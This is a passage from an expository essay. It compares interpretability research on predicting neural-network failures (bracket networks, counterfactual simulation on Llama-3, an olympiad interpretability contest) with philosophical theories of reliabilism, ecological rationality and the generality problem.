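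Even accurate models can contain crude heuristics. One model that could both add and subtract used the first digit of a question to predict the sign of the answer, since subtracting from a number that begins with 8 or 9 is less likely to give a negative result. The prediction is sometimes wrong, so the rest of the circuit has to correct it.

These results show that accurate networks share a circuit, but the team reports no similar count for the inaccurate ones. To find out whether inspecting a network can reveal unknown errors, researchers have to use its internals to predict its behaviour on inputs they haven't tried.

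### Same scores, different rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. For example, "(())" is valid and "(()))" is not. A network could learn to check that the brackets are properly nested, or just that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the training data didn't distinguish between them. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind.

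The team then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "())(". Some networks rejected nearly all of them and others accepted nearly all of them, so networks with the same test score had learned different rules.

On unfamiliar strings, a small third group of networks accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This heuristic would be right only 75% of the time on familiar strings, so the networks must have used something better there. The team thinks the heuristic is left over from early training, and the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. No test on familiar strings would have revealed it. All the networks in this group had one layer and were trained without a penalty on large weights.

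The team tried to predict which rule a network would follow by looking at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. In some networks, a head distinguished the positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which breaks proper nesting. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Knowing whether a network had such a head helped predict its behaviour even when the team already knew its training settings, such as the number of layers.

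Switching off these heads showed that some of them worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the network would follow it. In another experiment, with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, attention patterns again predicted the rule that networks followed on unfamiliar sentences, but switching off the heads did not change the networks' behaviour. An internal pattern can therefore be a useful sign of how a network works without causing its behaviour.

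People need some idea of how reliable such a symptom is before they can use it safely. Li and colleagues had hundreds of similar networks and could see how each one behaved on the unfamiliar data, but an engineer with a single large model has no similar networks to compare it with.

### Which answers can users trust when conditions change?

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers would be correct. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general language model, and gave it five kinds of task. In one, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. Earlier work had found that it solves this task by checking the price against each limit separately.

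The team's best method, counterfactual simulation, uses a form of patching. Suppose a question uses a lira sign instead of the familiar dollar sign. The researchers take the part of the model's activation that should hold the result of a comparison and copy it into the model's runs on several dollar questions that it answered correctly. They then check whether the outputs match what that result should produce. If they do, the model has probably handled the lira question with its usual mechanism, and the method predicts that its answer is right.

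The team compared this with two simpler methods. One measured confidence by the probability the model gave its own output. The other used a classifier that the team trained to recognize correct answers from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, without knowing what those activations do. For five of the ten changes in conditions, the table shows how well each method told correct answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC as in the X-ray study.

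| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Classifier on activations | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Working out which name comes next, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
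| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. But confidence did clearly better on the longer prompts in the last row. It also did slightly better on the exam questions in their ordinary form, with an AUC of 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues think this is because exam questions on subjects as different as law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so there was no detailed mechanism to check. On ordinary price questions, the classifier reached 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907.

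The mechanism was therefore most useful when conditions changed and the researchers knew how the model solved the task. Some of the advantage may come from testing on changes that had clearly reduced the model's accuracy. That is reasonable for studying failures, but it leaves unclear how much the method would help with the ordinary mix of changes users introduce.

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The bracket networks are a counterexample if this claim covers all networks, but the two studies predicted different things. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network had learned, and a leftover trace of learning can be enough for that. Huang and colleagues predicted whether one model would answer a particular question correctly, so they needed to know whether the mechanism had worked on that question. Even so, some activations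 in early layers strongly influenced the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

### Olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a contest to test whether such predictions work for models that solve very hard mathematics problems. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model would still solve most of the changed versions. For example, one problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of another segment, so the organizers can change the side lengths and calculate the new answer.

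The contest uses 180 problems and reserves 30 for the final test, which gives about 240 test cases across at least eight models. Early results from the organizers show that the task is hard. They tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion weights, in a setting where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier trained on the model's activations was right 58.37% of the time, with a stated uncertainty of 7.5 percentage points, so it may have been barely better than guessing. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence as it wrote out its reasoning was right 69.23% of the time, with an uncertainty of about 10 points.

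Neither of these methods involves understanding the mechanism, so they don't show what a better analysis could achieve. So far, the evidence that mechanisms predict failures comes from small networks and from fairly simple tasks in a mid-sized model. Štefánik and colleagues expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem usually won't be enough to predict how it performs on changed versions, but they say this is an assumption.

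### Why reliability gives a reason to look inside

Someone who accepts the reliability standard still has a reason to care about mechanisms. Nobody can observe a system's reliability over the whole range of situations that matter, so a tester has to infer it from a sample. If the mechanism helps to predict how the system will do in untested situations, it is evidence about reliability, just like the test score.

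The carry example can show how useful this evidence might be. Suppose that half of the networks a company trains can't carry through all five columns, and that one of the company's networks has just passed a test of 10,000 random sums. A sound network always passes, and a faulty one passes 64% of the time. Passing therefore lowers the chance that this network is faulty from 50% to only 39%.

Now suppose the company also inspects the circuit. Its method misses 10% of faulty networks and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the network passes the inspection as well, the chance of a fault falls to

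$$\frac{0.64 \times 0.1}{0.64 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} \approx 6.6\%.$$

The inspection is far from perfect, but it greatly changes what the company should believe, because it can detect the fault before a rare sum comes up.

In this argument, the mechanism matters only as far as it predicts errors. Someone who cares only about reliability would have no objection to a strange-looking heuristic if it worked in every situation the system would meet. They would also have no reason to prefer one of two networks that used different methods but made exactly the same mistakes. Anyone who thinks a proper process has value in itself needs a different argument.

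It also makes the quality of the inspection crucial. If the company's method passed faulty networks as often as sound ones, a pass would leave the chance of a fault at 39%, however convincing the circuit diagram looked. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, accept that many current methods fall short. In one case they cite, researchers studying chat conversations found a feature linked to a model's refusals, but the finding did not carry over to ordinary web text. An explanation that holds only on the data used to find it is little help in predicting how a model will behave in new conditions.

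### Testing chosen hard cases instead

The company could also have asked each network to add 99,999 and 1. This test would take a fraction of a second, and a network with this fault would fail it. Similarly, a few strings with brackets in the wrong order would show which rule each bracket network follows. When people know what might go wrong and can check the answers, testing chosen hard cases usually works better than inspection.

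This approach has worked with natural language too. Lee and colleagues describe a popular test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Researchers found that models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the sentences, which exposed a shortcut without anyone having to examine the models' neurons.

Inspection takes much more work than measuring confidence. Counterfactual simulation has to run the model many times for each answer, once for every familiar question that receives the copied activation, whereas measuring confidence adds almost no computation to producing the answer. Someone also has to discover the mechanism first. The Olympiad contest allows each entry up to an hour per problem on a machine with eight graphics processors. A tester could probably use that hour to have the model attempt many changed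 versions of the problem, which is how the organizers determine the correct predictions.

Hard test cases can be difficult to make. For the contest, mathematicians had to turn the solution of each problem into a short program that could generate new versions with known answers. In many real uses, nobody can do this. A doctor who asks about an unusual patient can't check the system against a thousand similar patients with certain diagnoses, and may have no way to check even the one answer. A method that can flag a likely mistake when the right answer is unknown is much more valuable in such cases. The system's confidence can also flag mistakes, but in the price task it became a poor guide as soon as the currency sign changed.

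The bigger difficulty is that someone has to think of the hard case. Lee and colleagues note that people often discovered shortcuts by chance or intuition, and they hope that inspection could find them more systematically. This has not yet happened with arithmetic in general language models. Nikankin and colleagues described the heuristics in Llama3-8B but did not predict which sums it would get wrong.

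Inspecting a model's mechanism also requires unusual cases. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model produce masculine words might respond to doctors or to men, and no example from the training data could show which. To find out, a researcher has to give the model a sentence about a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor.

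Analyzing the mechanism and testing the model work best together. Analysis of the one-layer network indicated which carries should cause errors, and tests on sums such as 445 + 555 confirmed it. A tester might not have tried those sums without the analysis, and the predicted fault was only a plausible hypothesis about some attention heads until it was tested.

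## Can a shortcut be rational because it is reliable?

People who build or use AI systems care about reliability because they want to avoid wrong answers. Some philosophers go further and claim that reliability is what justifies a belief. If they are right, the fact that a shortcut usually works is enough to justify using it.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave this view, process reliabilism, its classic form. He wanted to explain why people count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified without using terms such as "good grounds", which already contain the judgement he was trying to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes this as a major part of the view's appeal, since one can define reliability without first deciding what counts as evidence or knowledge.

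Goldman gives the example of a man called Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. A mathematical truth can't be false, so Nelson's belief can't turn out wrong. It still isn't justified, and Goldman concluded that justification must depend on what causes a belief.

Goldman proposed that reliability explains why perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization don't. The first three mostly produce true beliefs, and the others often produce false ones. Reliability and justification both come in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one in the distance, because people make fewer mistakes about animals they see clearly. The process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief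 can be false. Goldman doesn't say exactly how reliable it must be, because he thinks the ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point.

Goldman cares how a belief was formed, but he judges each process only by its results, so his theory supports the reliability standard.

### Justified without knowing why

On this theory, people can have justified beliefs without being able to say what justifies them. Suppose someone read in a good encyclopedia that Lincoln was born in 1809 and has since forgotten where she read it. Her belief is still justified, because reading a good source and remembering what it said are both reliable. Goldman also wanted to allow that animals and young children can have justified beliefs, though they have no views about where their beliefs come from. By the same reasoning, Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong account of how it adds would not count against its sums.

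A reliable process isn't always enough, though. In another of Goldman's examples, Jones's parents convincingly tell him that his memories of being seven are false. They are lying and his memories are accurate, but if he ignores them and goes on trusting his memories, those beliefs don't seem justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the person must have had no other reliable process available, such as properly considering evidence they already had, that would have led them to drop the belief. Similarly, someone with good evidence that a chatbot gets dates wrong can't justifiably go on trusting its dates, even if that evidence is misleading.

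Reasoning needs separate treatment because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman requires it to be conditionally reliable, meaning that most of its conclusions are true when its inputs are true. He also requires the inputs to be justified. When o3 stated the intended rule for a puzzle but misread the colours in the grid, it may have been applying a conditionally reliable process to incorrect input.

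Long chains of reasoning are a problem for Goldman's principles of justification. If each of 20 steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Under Goldman's principles, the conclusion is still justified if 95% is reliable enough for each step. He concedes this in a note, and replies that he was describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing the problem. That reply doesn't much help someone deciding whether to trust a proof with hundreds of steps.

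### Believing a machine that nobody can fully check

Goldman counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief, though with some hesitation. But when someone believes a computer's output, much of what determines whether the belief is true happens outside that person's head. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended reliabilism to such cases. Under their view, called computational reliabilism, a belief about the result of a computer simulation is justified if a reliable computational process produced it. Durán later applied the idea to machine learning.

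The theory is meant for systems too complex for anyone to check every step. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán contrasts it with the more common approach of justifying an algorithm's output by revealing its internal functions and variables. He looks for the justification outside the algorithm.

Unlike Goldman's account, computational reliabilism requires that the user, or someone acting for the user, be able to give reasons for thinking that the system is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists the four kinds of reasons that Durán and Formanek accept. The first is verification and validation, which roughly means checking that the program does what its designers intended and that its results match known facts. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when the inputs or assumptions change. The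 other two are the system's record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

People can gather this evidence without finding a circuit, but how much it shows depends on the conditions in which they gather it. The COVID-19 X-ray models did extremely well on new images from their own datasets, so they would have passed a validation study that used only those images. Robustness analysis would have exposed the problem if it had included images from another hospital.

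Schmidt and Blatt think the theory is also wrong about which process has to be reliable. A person's belief results from the computer's output and their interpretation of it, so the process includes the user. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful.

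Suppose 95 of every 100 such labels are right. A novice who believes them all is right 95% of the time. An experienced operator knows that the robot confuses doors with tall cabinets in poor light, so she withholds judgement on eight, four of which are wrong. She believes the other 92, and 91 of those are right, or about 99%. The same machine is therefore part of two processes with different reliabilities.

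Schmidt and Blatt also want the required reliability to rise with the ethical stakes. They use a well-known example from philosophy in which a man drives past a crowded bank on a Friday and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If missing a deadline would cost him a small fine, people may agree that he knows the bank will be open. They hesitate if missing it would be disastrous, although his evidence is the same. An error in the robot's radiation map could endanger the public, so beliefs based on the map would need to be true much more often than beliefs about doors.

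Philosophers disagree about this, as Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge. One can keep a single standard for justified belief and say that high stakes call for more checking before acting. The practical advice for a police officer outside a contaminated laboratory is the same either way.

Most users can't assess a complex system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt add independent certifiers to the things that can justify trust. Certifiers would test how people use the system as well as how the machine performs. They would also need a "construction model", a document describing the main components, the design choices, and the problems the developers foresaw. Schmidt and Blatt accept that this brings some transparency back into the theory, though far less than a full account of the mechanism.

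### Why ignoring information can reduce error

Some of the best evidence for judging methods by their results comes from research on human judgement. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, discuss statistical prediction rules, simple formulas that predict an outcome from a few facts. On a wide variety of problems, these rules have been at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more so. If a formula is right more often than an expert, it seems perverse to prefer the expert just because experts can usually give a much richer explanation of their predictions.

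The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed this line of thought into a theory called ecological rationality. It builds on Herbert Simon's idea that rational behaviour depends on both a person's abilities and the structure of the task. According to the theory, a method is ecologically rational compared with another if it does better in a given environment by some measure. The measure is usually accuracy, but it can also be speed or how little information the method needs.

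Dusi, in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, a 2024 defence of the link between Gigerenzer's work and Goldman's, explains the theory with the problem of choosing the more creditworthy of two companies. The available clues, or cues, might be each company's financial flexibility, its efficiency and the qualifications of its staff. Each cue has a validity, the share of correct choices it gives when it favours one company over the other:

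$$v = \frac{C}{C + W}$$

$C$ is the number of correct choices and $W$ is the number of wrong ones. If the companies differed in financial flexibility in 100 past pairs, and choosing on that basis was correct in 80 of them, the validity of financial flexibility is 0.8.

Someone using the take-the-best heuristic starts with the cue that has the highest validity. If that cue favours one company, they choose that company and ignore the other cues. Otherwise they move to the next most valid cue, and if no cue distinguishes the companies, they guess. A more thorough method is to add up the validities of the cues that favour each company and choose the company with the higher total.

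Suppose the three cues have validities of 0.80 for flexible finances, 0.75 for efficiency and 0.70 for staff qualifications. Company A has flexible finances, while company B is more efficient and has better qualified staff. Take-the-best chooses A because finances are the most valid cue. The weighted sum chooses B, by 1.45 to 0.80.

It may seem that the thorough method must be at least as accurate, since it uses everything take-the-best uses and more. This overlooks the fact that people have to learn from a limited number of past cases how much each cue matters. Statisticians divide the error of a prediction method into parts:

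$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far the method's average prediction is from the truth, where the average is taken across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no method can predict.

If a simple method is off by 3 on average and has a variance of 4, its expected squared error is $3^2 + 4 = 13$, ignoring noise. A complex method with no bias but a variance of 25 has an error of 25, because it fits accidental patterns in its small sample. If four times as much data cuts both variances to a quarter, the errors become 10 and 6.25, and the complex method has the smaller error. So using less information can help when data are scarce, but the advantage can disappear as data accumulate.

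Dusi mentions several successes for simple methods. In one study, picking the player with the more familiar name predicted the winners of Wimbledon matches better than official rankings or experts did. In others, short decision trees predicted bank failures and detected depressed mood more accurately than complex statistical models. These results show that heuristics can outperform other methods, but not how often they do, since researchers who support the theory are likely to study tasks where they expect simple methods to do well.

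### One heuristic in three settings

A made-up example shows how much the setting matters. An analyst compares pairs of companies using three cues. For simplicity, each cue always favours one company or the other, and the cues make mistakes independently. Take-the-best then always picks the company favoured by the top cue on the analyst's list, while the weighted sum picks the company that at least two cues favour.

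| Companies | Validity of each cue, in the analyst's order | Take-the-best | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 95%, 80%, 65% | 95% | 91% |
| Start-ups | 80%, 75%, 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Foreign | 45%, 80%, 65% | 45% | 70% |

She judges the foreign companies with the same cue order and weights she learned from established ones, but different accounting rules make her top cue misleading.

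Take-the-best does well with established companies because the top cue is so much better than the others. Ecological rationality researchers call such an environment non-compensatory, meaning that each cue's weight $W_j$ is greater than the weights of all the later cues combined:

$$W_j > \sum_{k>j} W_k$$

The weights 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ satisfy this condition. When cues are independent, the best weight for a cue with validity $v$ is $\ln(v/(1-v))$, which gives 2.94, 1.39 and 0.62 for the established companies. The top cue should therefore outweigh the other two combined. In the weighted sum, the other two outweigh it because the sum uses the validities themselves as weights, which gives the weaker cues too much weight. For start-ups, the best weights are 1.39, 1.10 and 0.85, so the two weaker cues should outweigh the top cue when they agree.

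Dusi argues from differences like these that reliability must be relative to an environment. Goldman originally judged a process only by whether it tends to produce true beliefs, and in 1986 he listed ignoring relevant evidence among the unreliable processes. Take-the-best ignores relevant evidence by design, so it would seem irrational everywhere. Dusi proposes instead that a method is rational in a given environment if and only if it usually produces true beliefs there under normal conditions. Requiring normal conditions excludes cases in which, for example, a hidden helper makes a bad method succeed. The environment includes the available information, the time pressure and the reasoner's own abilities.

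He also thinks ecological rationality needs a minimum level of accuracy. By Gigerenzer's comparative definition, a method that is right 30% of the time would be rational compared with one that is right 20% of the time, and nobody would accept that.

The relativized theory handles two rows of the table well, since take-the-best is reliable for established companies and unreliable for foreign ones. But Dusi goes too far when he says that take-the-best is irrational in all compensatory environments because it usually produces false beliefs there. In a compensatory environment, the later cues can outweigh the top one. The start-ups are such an environment, and take-the-best is right about them 80% of the time. Another method does better, but that doesn't make take-the-best unreliable.

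On a reliabilist view, even an X-ray model that relies on the letter in the corner of the image could be rational at a hospital where the letter reliably accompanies the disease, provided that nobody uses the model elsewhere. In practice, the user has to know which environment they are in, and doctors at a new hospital might not know that the style of the letter matters.

### Reliability, cost and importance

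*Strategic Reliabilism* (Bishop and Trout, 2008) evaluates ways of reasoning rather than beliefs. Bishop and Trout rate each way of reasoning by how reliable it is on the problems a person can expect to face, how much effort it takes, and how important those problems are.

They want reliability to be robust, meaning a method should work on many problems and do about equally well on different kinds. Human vision, for instance, is usually reliable, but less so for colours under artificial light. Someone who knows this can avoid judging colours in that light, and so make fewer but more reliable judgements.

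The analyst faces the same choice. If 90% of her pairs are established companies and the rest are foreign, take-the-best gets 90% right overall and the weighted sum gets 89%, but take-the-best fails badly on the foreign ones. She can check where each company is based, then use take-the-best for the established companies and the weighted sum for the foreign ones. This takes a little more effort but raises her accuracy to about 92.5%.

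Bishop and Trout use time as a rough measure of effort. A quick method that takes one minute per question and is right 90% of the time yields, on average, 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones in an hour. A method that takes ten minutes per question and is right 95% of the time answers only six questions in that hour, and averages 5.7 right. The quick method is clearly better for sorting routine mail, but it may be a poor choice for six questions where any wrong answer could get someone fired.

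The philosopher Ram Neta objected that the resources reasoning takes and the importance of the problem have nothing to do with how well someone reasons. Bishop and Trout reply with the example of a man who reasons reliably about the distance between his shoelaces while he falls down stairs and forgets to eat. They don't think he reasons as well as someone who reasons just as reliably about how to prevent a nuclear war. The reply is more convincing as a criticism of the man's choice of problem than of his conclusions. Forming a belief about the shoelaces was a waste of his time, but the belief may be as well justified as any belief could be.

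They also require people to acquire their methods properly. If someone adopts a reliable method through wishful thinking, or gets one from a brain injury, the method may be excellent on its own, but the reasoning as a whole is not. Bishop and Trout suggest that a method is properly acquired if the process that led to it tends to produce reliable methods. The same test could apply to training a neural network. Training tends to produce mechanisms that work on data like the training data, so it might pass the test for familiar problems but fail it for unfamiliar ones.

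### Which process produced the answer?

All these theories need a way to choose which process to rate, and this is hard. One person's glance through a window happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process can be right 90% of the time, and every event belongs to many types.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that a maple is nearby. The process that produced her belief belongs to several types, which differ in reliability. It is an instance of vision, which is fairly reliable, of recognizing the shape of maple leaves, which is more reliable, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, the window), which usually fails. Until reliabilists say which type determines justification, their theory doesn't imply anything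 about whether Smith's belief is justified.

The same thing happens with a sum. Suppose Llama3-8B correctly completes "147 + 85 =" with 232, and a user believes it. These success rates are invented, except that the one for addition is close to the 97% that Nikankin and colleagues measured with numbers up to 300:

| Description of the process | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Language model output | 75% |
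| Addition below 1,000 | 97% |
| Addition by these neurons | 60% |

If a reliable process has to be right 90% of the time, the user's belief is justified only on the second description. The theory would be empty if we first decided whether the belief seems justified and then chose a description to match. Conee and Feldman compare this to explaining every horse race by saying that a "suitable" type of horse won, which explains nothing unless someone can say in advance what makes a horse suitable.

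Always choosing the narrowest description doesn't work either. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the process "this model adding 147 and 85" is either always right or always wrong. Every correct answer would then come from a perfectly reliable process, and no wrong answer would, so "justified" would just mean "true". Goldman noticed the danger of very narrow types in his original paper and suggested that ordinary thinking uses broad ones, but he could not state the rule it follows.

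Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". They require a solution to follow a general principle, give believable verdicts, and keep the reliabilist idea that the workings of the process matter. They argue that everyday process types are too broad. A hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. Scientific types fail because the same event falls under too many of them, including electrochemical, perceptual and visual processes. And a reliabilist who recognized only two types, "based on adequate evidence" and "based on inadequate evidence", would in effect have given up reliabilism.

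### Choosing the type by its algorithm

In 2004 the philosopher James Beebe proposed identifying a process's type by starting with all the processes that use the same algorithm to solve the same problem in the same kind of cognitive system. The type is then narrowed for as long as some way of dividing it separates more accurate processes from less accurate ones.

For the model's sum, Beebe's rule would start with all additions by the same algorithm. If sums that involve carrying go wrong more often, 147 + 85 belongs to the narrower class of sums with a carry. If sums that carry twice go wrong more often still, the class narrows again. Unless something stops the narrowing, it ends with classes in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Critics proved in 2013 that the rule either fails to pick out a definite type or leads to this result, which makes reliability the same thing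 as truth.

In *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019), Lyons keeps the algorithm but stops the narrowing in a different way. He defines the type as the complete algorithm that produced the belief, together with the values of its parameters. Parameters are general conditions that affect processing across a wide range of inputs, such as poor light, drunkenness or divided attention. He uses "algorithm" broadly, for any step-by-step way of turning inputs into outputs, so a heuristic or a lookup table counts.

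Lyons illustrates this with three ways to multiply. One system might look up every product in a large table, another might add the first number repeatedly, and a third might use the method taught in school. All three compute the same function, but they use different algorithms and therefore different processes. But psychologists don't think that recognizing a ukulele takes a different visual process from recognizing a candle, and Lyons uses such limits to keep process types from becoming too narrow.

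The pupils who reduced 16/64 to 1/4 show what this achieves. Ana's type is crossing out a digit that ends the top number and begins the bottom one. This can be done to 360 proper fractions with two-digit numbers and no zeros, and it gives the right answer for only four of them, or about 1%. Her success can no longer be counted as reliable by describing what she did as "reducing 16/64". Ben's type is looking up a complete table, which is always right for two-digit fractions. Dov uses the proper procedure, but his sleepiness is a parameter, and he is right only half the time when half-asleep, so his answer isn't justified, while Ben's is.

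This seems to bring the mechanism back into a theory meant to do without it, but that is not a serious problem for Goldman, who always said that the causes of a belief matter and never required the believer to know them. In Lyons's version, the mechanism determines which success rate is relevant, but being the proper mechanism doesn't make a belief any more rational, so Ben's use of his table counts as fully rational even though he never reduces a fraction.

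Computational reliabilism is more vulnerable, because it holds that people must give reasons for trusting a system but need not look inside it. This still works if a model always adds in the same way, since testing the model also tests its algorithm. But some systems can do a task in more than one way. Lyons gives the example of people reading aloud, who can either recognize a whole word or sound out its letters. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions with a method that is right 99% of the time, and the rest with a fallback that is right half the time. Tests will show an accuracy of about 94%, which isn't the reliability of either method. To know how reliable a particular answer is, someone needs a way to tell which method produced it.

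Lyons's solution is also harder to apply to language models than to people. He relies on cognitive psychologists to identify the algorithms, but researchers who study neural networks have no agreed way to do this. If all the heuristic neurons that Llama3-8B uses for addition make up one algorithm, its success rate is 97%. If each combination of neurons is a separate algorithm, there may be a huge number of types with very few sums in each, and the theory has the same problem as Beebe's rule. The helix and the bag of heuristics can describe the same neurons, so we may understand the circuit well and still not know how many algorithms it contains.

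Some reliabilists deny that they have to solve this problem. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) argues that the theory can be reasonable without an informative account of which type of process matters. This defense has some merit, because the difficulty isn't limited to reliabilism. Anyone who thinks "this model is usually right about such questions, so it is probably right now" has to decide what "such questions" are. Insurers face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a customer as a driver, a young driver or a young driver in a fast car. They usually choose the narrowest group for which they have good data.

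A user could do the same with an AI system, and use what they learn from inspecting its mechanism to define narrower groups when the differences are large enough to matter. This is a sensible way to decide how much to trust an answer, but it doesn't fully solve the philosophical problem. The groups would change whenever someone collected more data, and that should not make a belief formed years ago more or less justified.

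## What is missing from an answer that is reliable but reached the wrong way?

The generality problem concerns how to measure reliability. Other critics of reliabilism assume that a process is reliable, however we measure it, and argue that a belief it produces can still fall short.

### Norman and Mr. Truetemp

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence either way about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day the power makes him believe that the President is in New York City, though he has no vision of the President and no reason for the belief occurs to him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, process reliabilism seems to imply that Norman's belief is justified, but BonJour thought it clearly wasn't.

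Keith Lehrer's 1990 example replaces the psychic power with a device. While Mr. Truetemp is in hospital for something else, surgeons implant an accurate thermometer in his head and connect it to his brain. He then automatically forms true beliefs about the temperature, without knowing about the thermometer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* notes that he, like Norman, seems to believe blindly.

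Unlike the man at the stopped clock, neither man is right by luck. If the President had been in Chicago, Norman would have believed that instead. Goldman's condition about other available processes doesn't explain what is wrong either. It applies to a clairvoyant who ignores scientific evidence against clairvoyance, because she would drop her belief if she used that evidence, but Norman has no such evidence.

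In one of several other replies, Goldman proposed in 1986 that to justify a belief, a process must be reliable in "normal worlds", which are possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Clairvoyance doesn't work in those worlds, so Norman's belief isn't justified. But this implies that clairvoyance could never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked as well as eyesight and everyone relied on it.

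In 1992, Alvin Goldman suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and judge new cases by their resemblance to those on the lists. Most people's bad list includes extrasensory perception, which Norman's clairvoyance resembles. This plausibly explains why people call Norman's belief unjustified, but it doesn't show that they are right. Someone with guesswork on their bad list might reject a bag of heuristics because it resembles guessing, even after learning that it gets 97% of sums right.

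Lyons instead adds a condition to the theory, that a belief that doesn't come from reasoning is justified only if the system behind it developed through both learning and innate constraints, as human eyesight did. Truetemp's thermometer would fail this test, and so would Norman's power if he got it from a recent encounter with radioactive waste. Juan Comesaña requires the believer to base the belief on some evidence, and Norman has none.

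Comesaña's diagnosis seems closer to the truth. Suppose Norman writes down his next 50 beliefs about the President's location, checks them against the newspapers, and finds that all 50 were correct. His clairvoyance hasn't changed, and he still has no idea how it works, but it no longer seems irrational for him to trust it. Philosophers often compare such cases with chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones without knowing how they do it. Many people would say that a chicken-sexer knows the sex of a chick, probably partly because chicken-sexers can find out how often they are right. So the main thing Norman lacks is evidence that his power is reliable, and he doesn't need a different mechanism.

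Evidence that a source is reliable has to come from outside that source. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable. Her check was worthless because no reading could have counted against the gauge. Someone who decides that a chatbot is accurate because its answers always agree with what they learned from it earlier is making the same mistake.

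### The careful victim of a demon

If Norman's case shows that reliability isn't enough for justification, another case seems to show that it isn't necessary. In it, someone has had exactly the same experiences as you and reasons exactly as you do, but a demon produces all her experiences, and the objects she seems to see don't exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument that philosophers drew from this case in the early 1980s. The victim seems no less justified in her beliefs than you are in yours, yet the processes that produce her beliefs are completely unreliable. So a belief can be justified even if no reliable process produced it.

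Some reliabilists deny that the victim's beliefs are justified. Critics find this too harsh, because she reasons as carefully as anyone could and it is hard to say where her reasoning goes wrong. But a belief can be unjustified without being the believer's fault. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled it has done the wrong thing, though nobody would blame her. The victim's beliefs could likewise be unjustified but excusable.

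Goldman wanted to better accommodate the intuition that the victim of a deceiving demon is justified. On his normal worlds theory, she is justified because perception is reliable in normal worlds. In 1988 he replaced that theory with a distinction between strong justification, which requires a process that is reliable in the believer's own environment, and weak justification, which the victim has because she is blameless. BonJour objected that this gives her only a lesser kind of justification, while people think she is at least as justified as we are.

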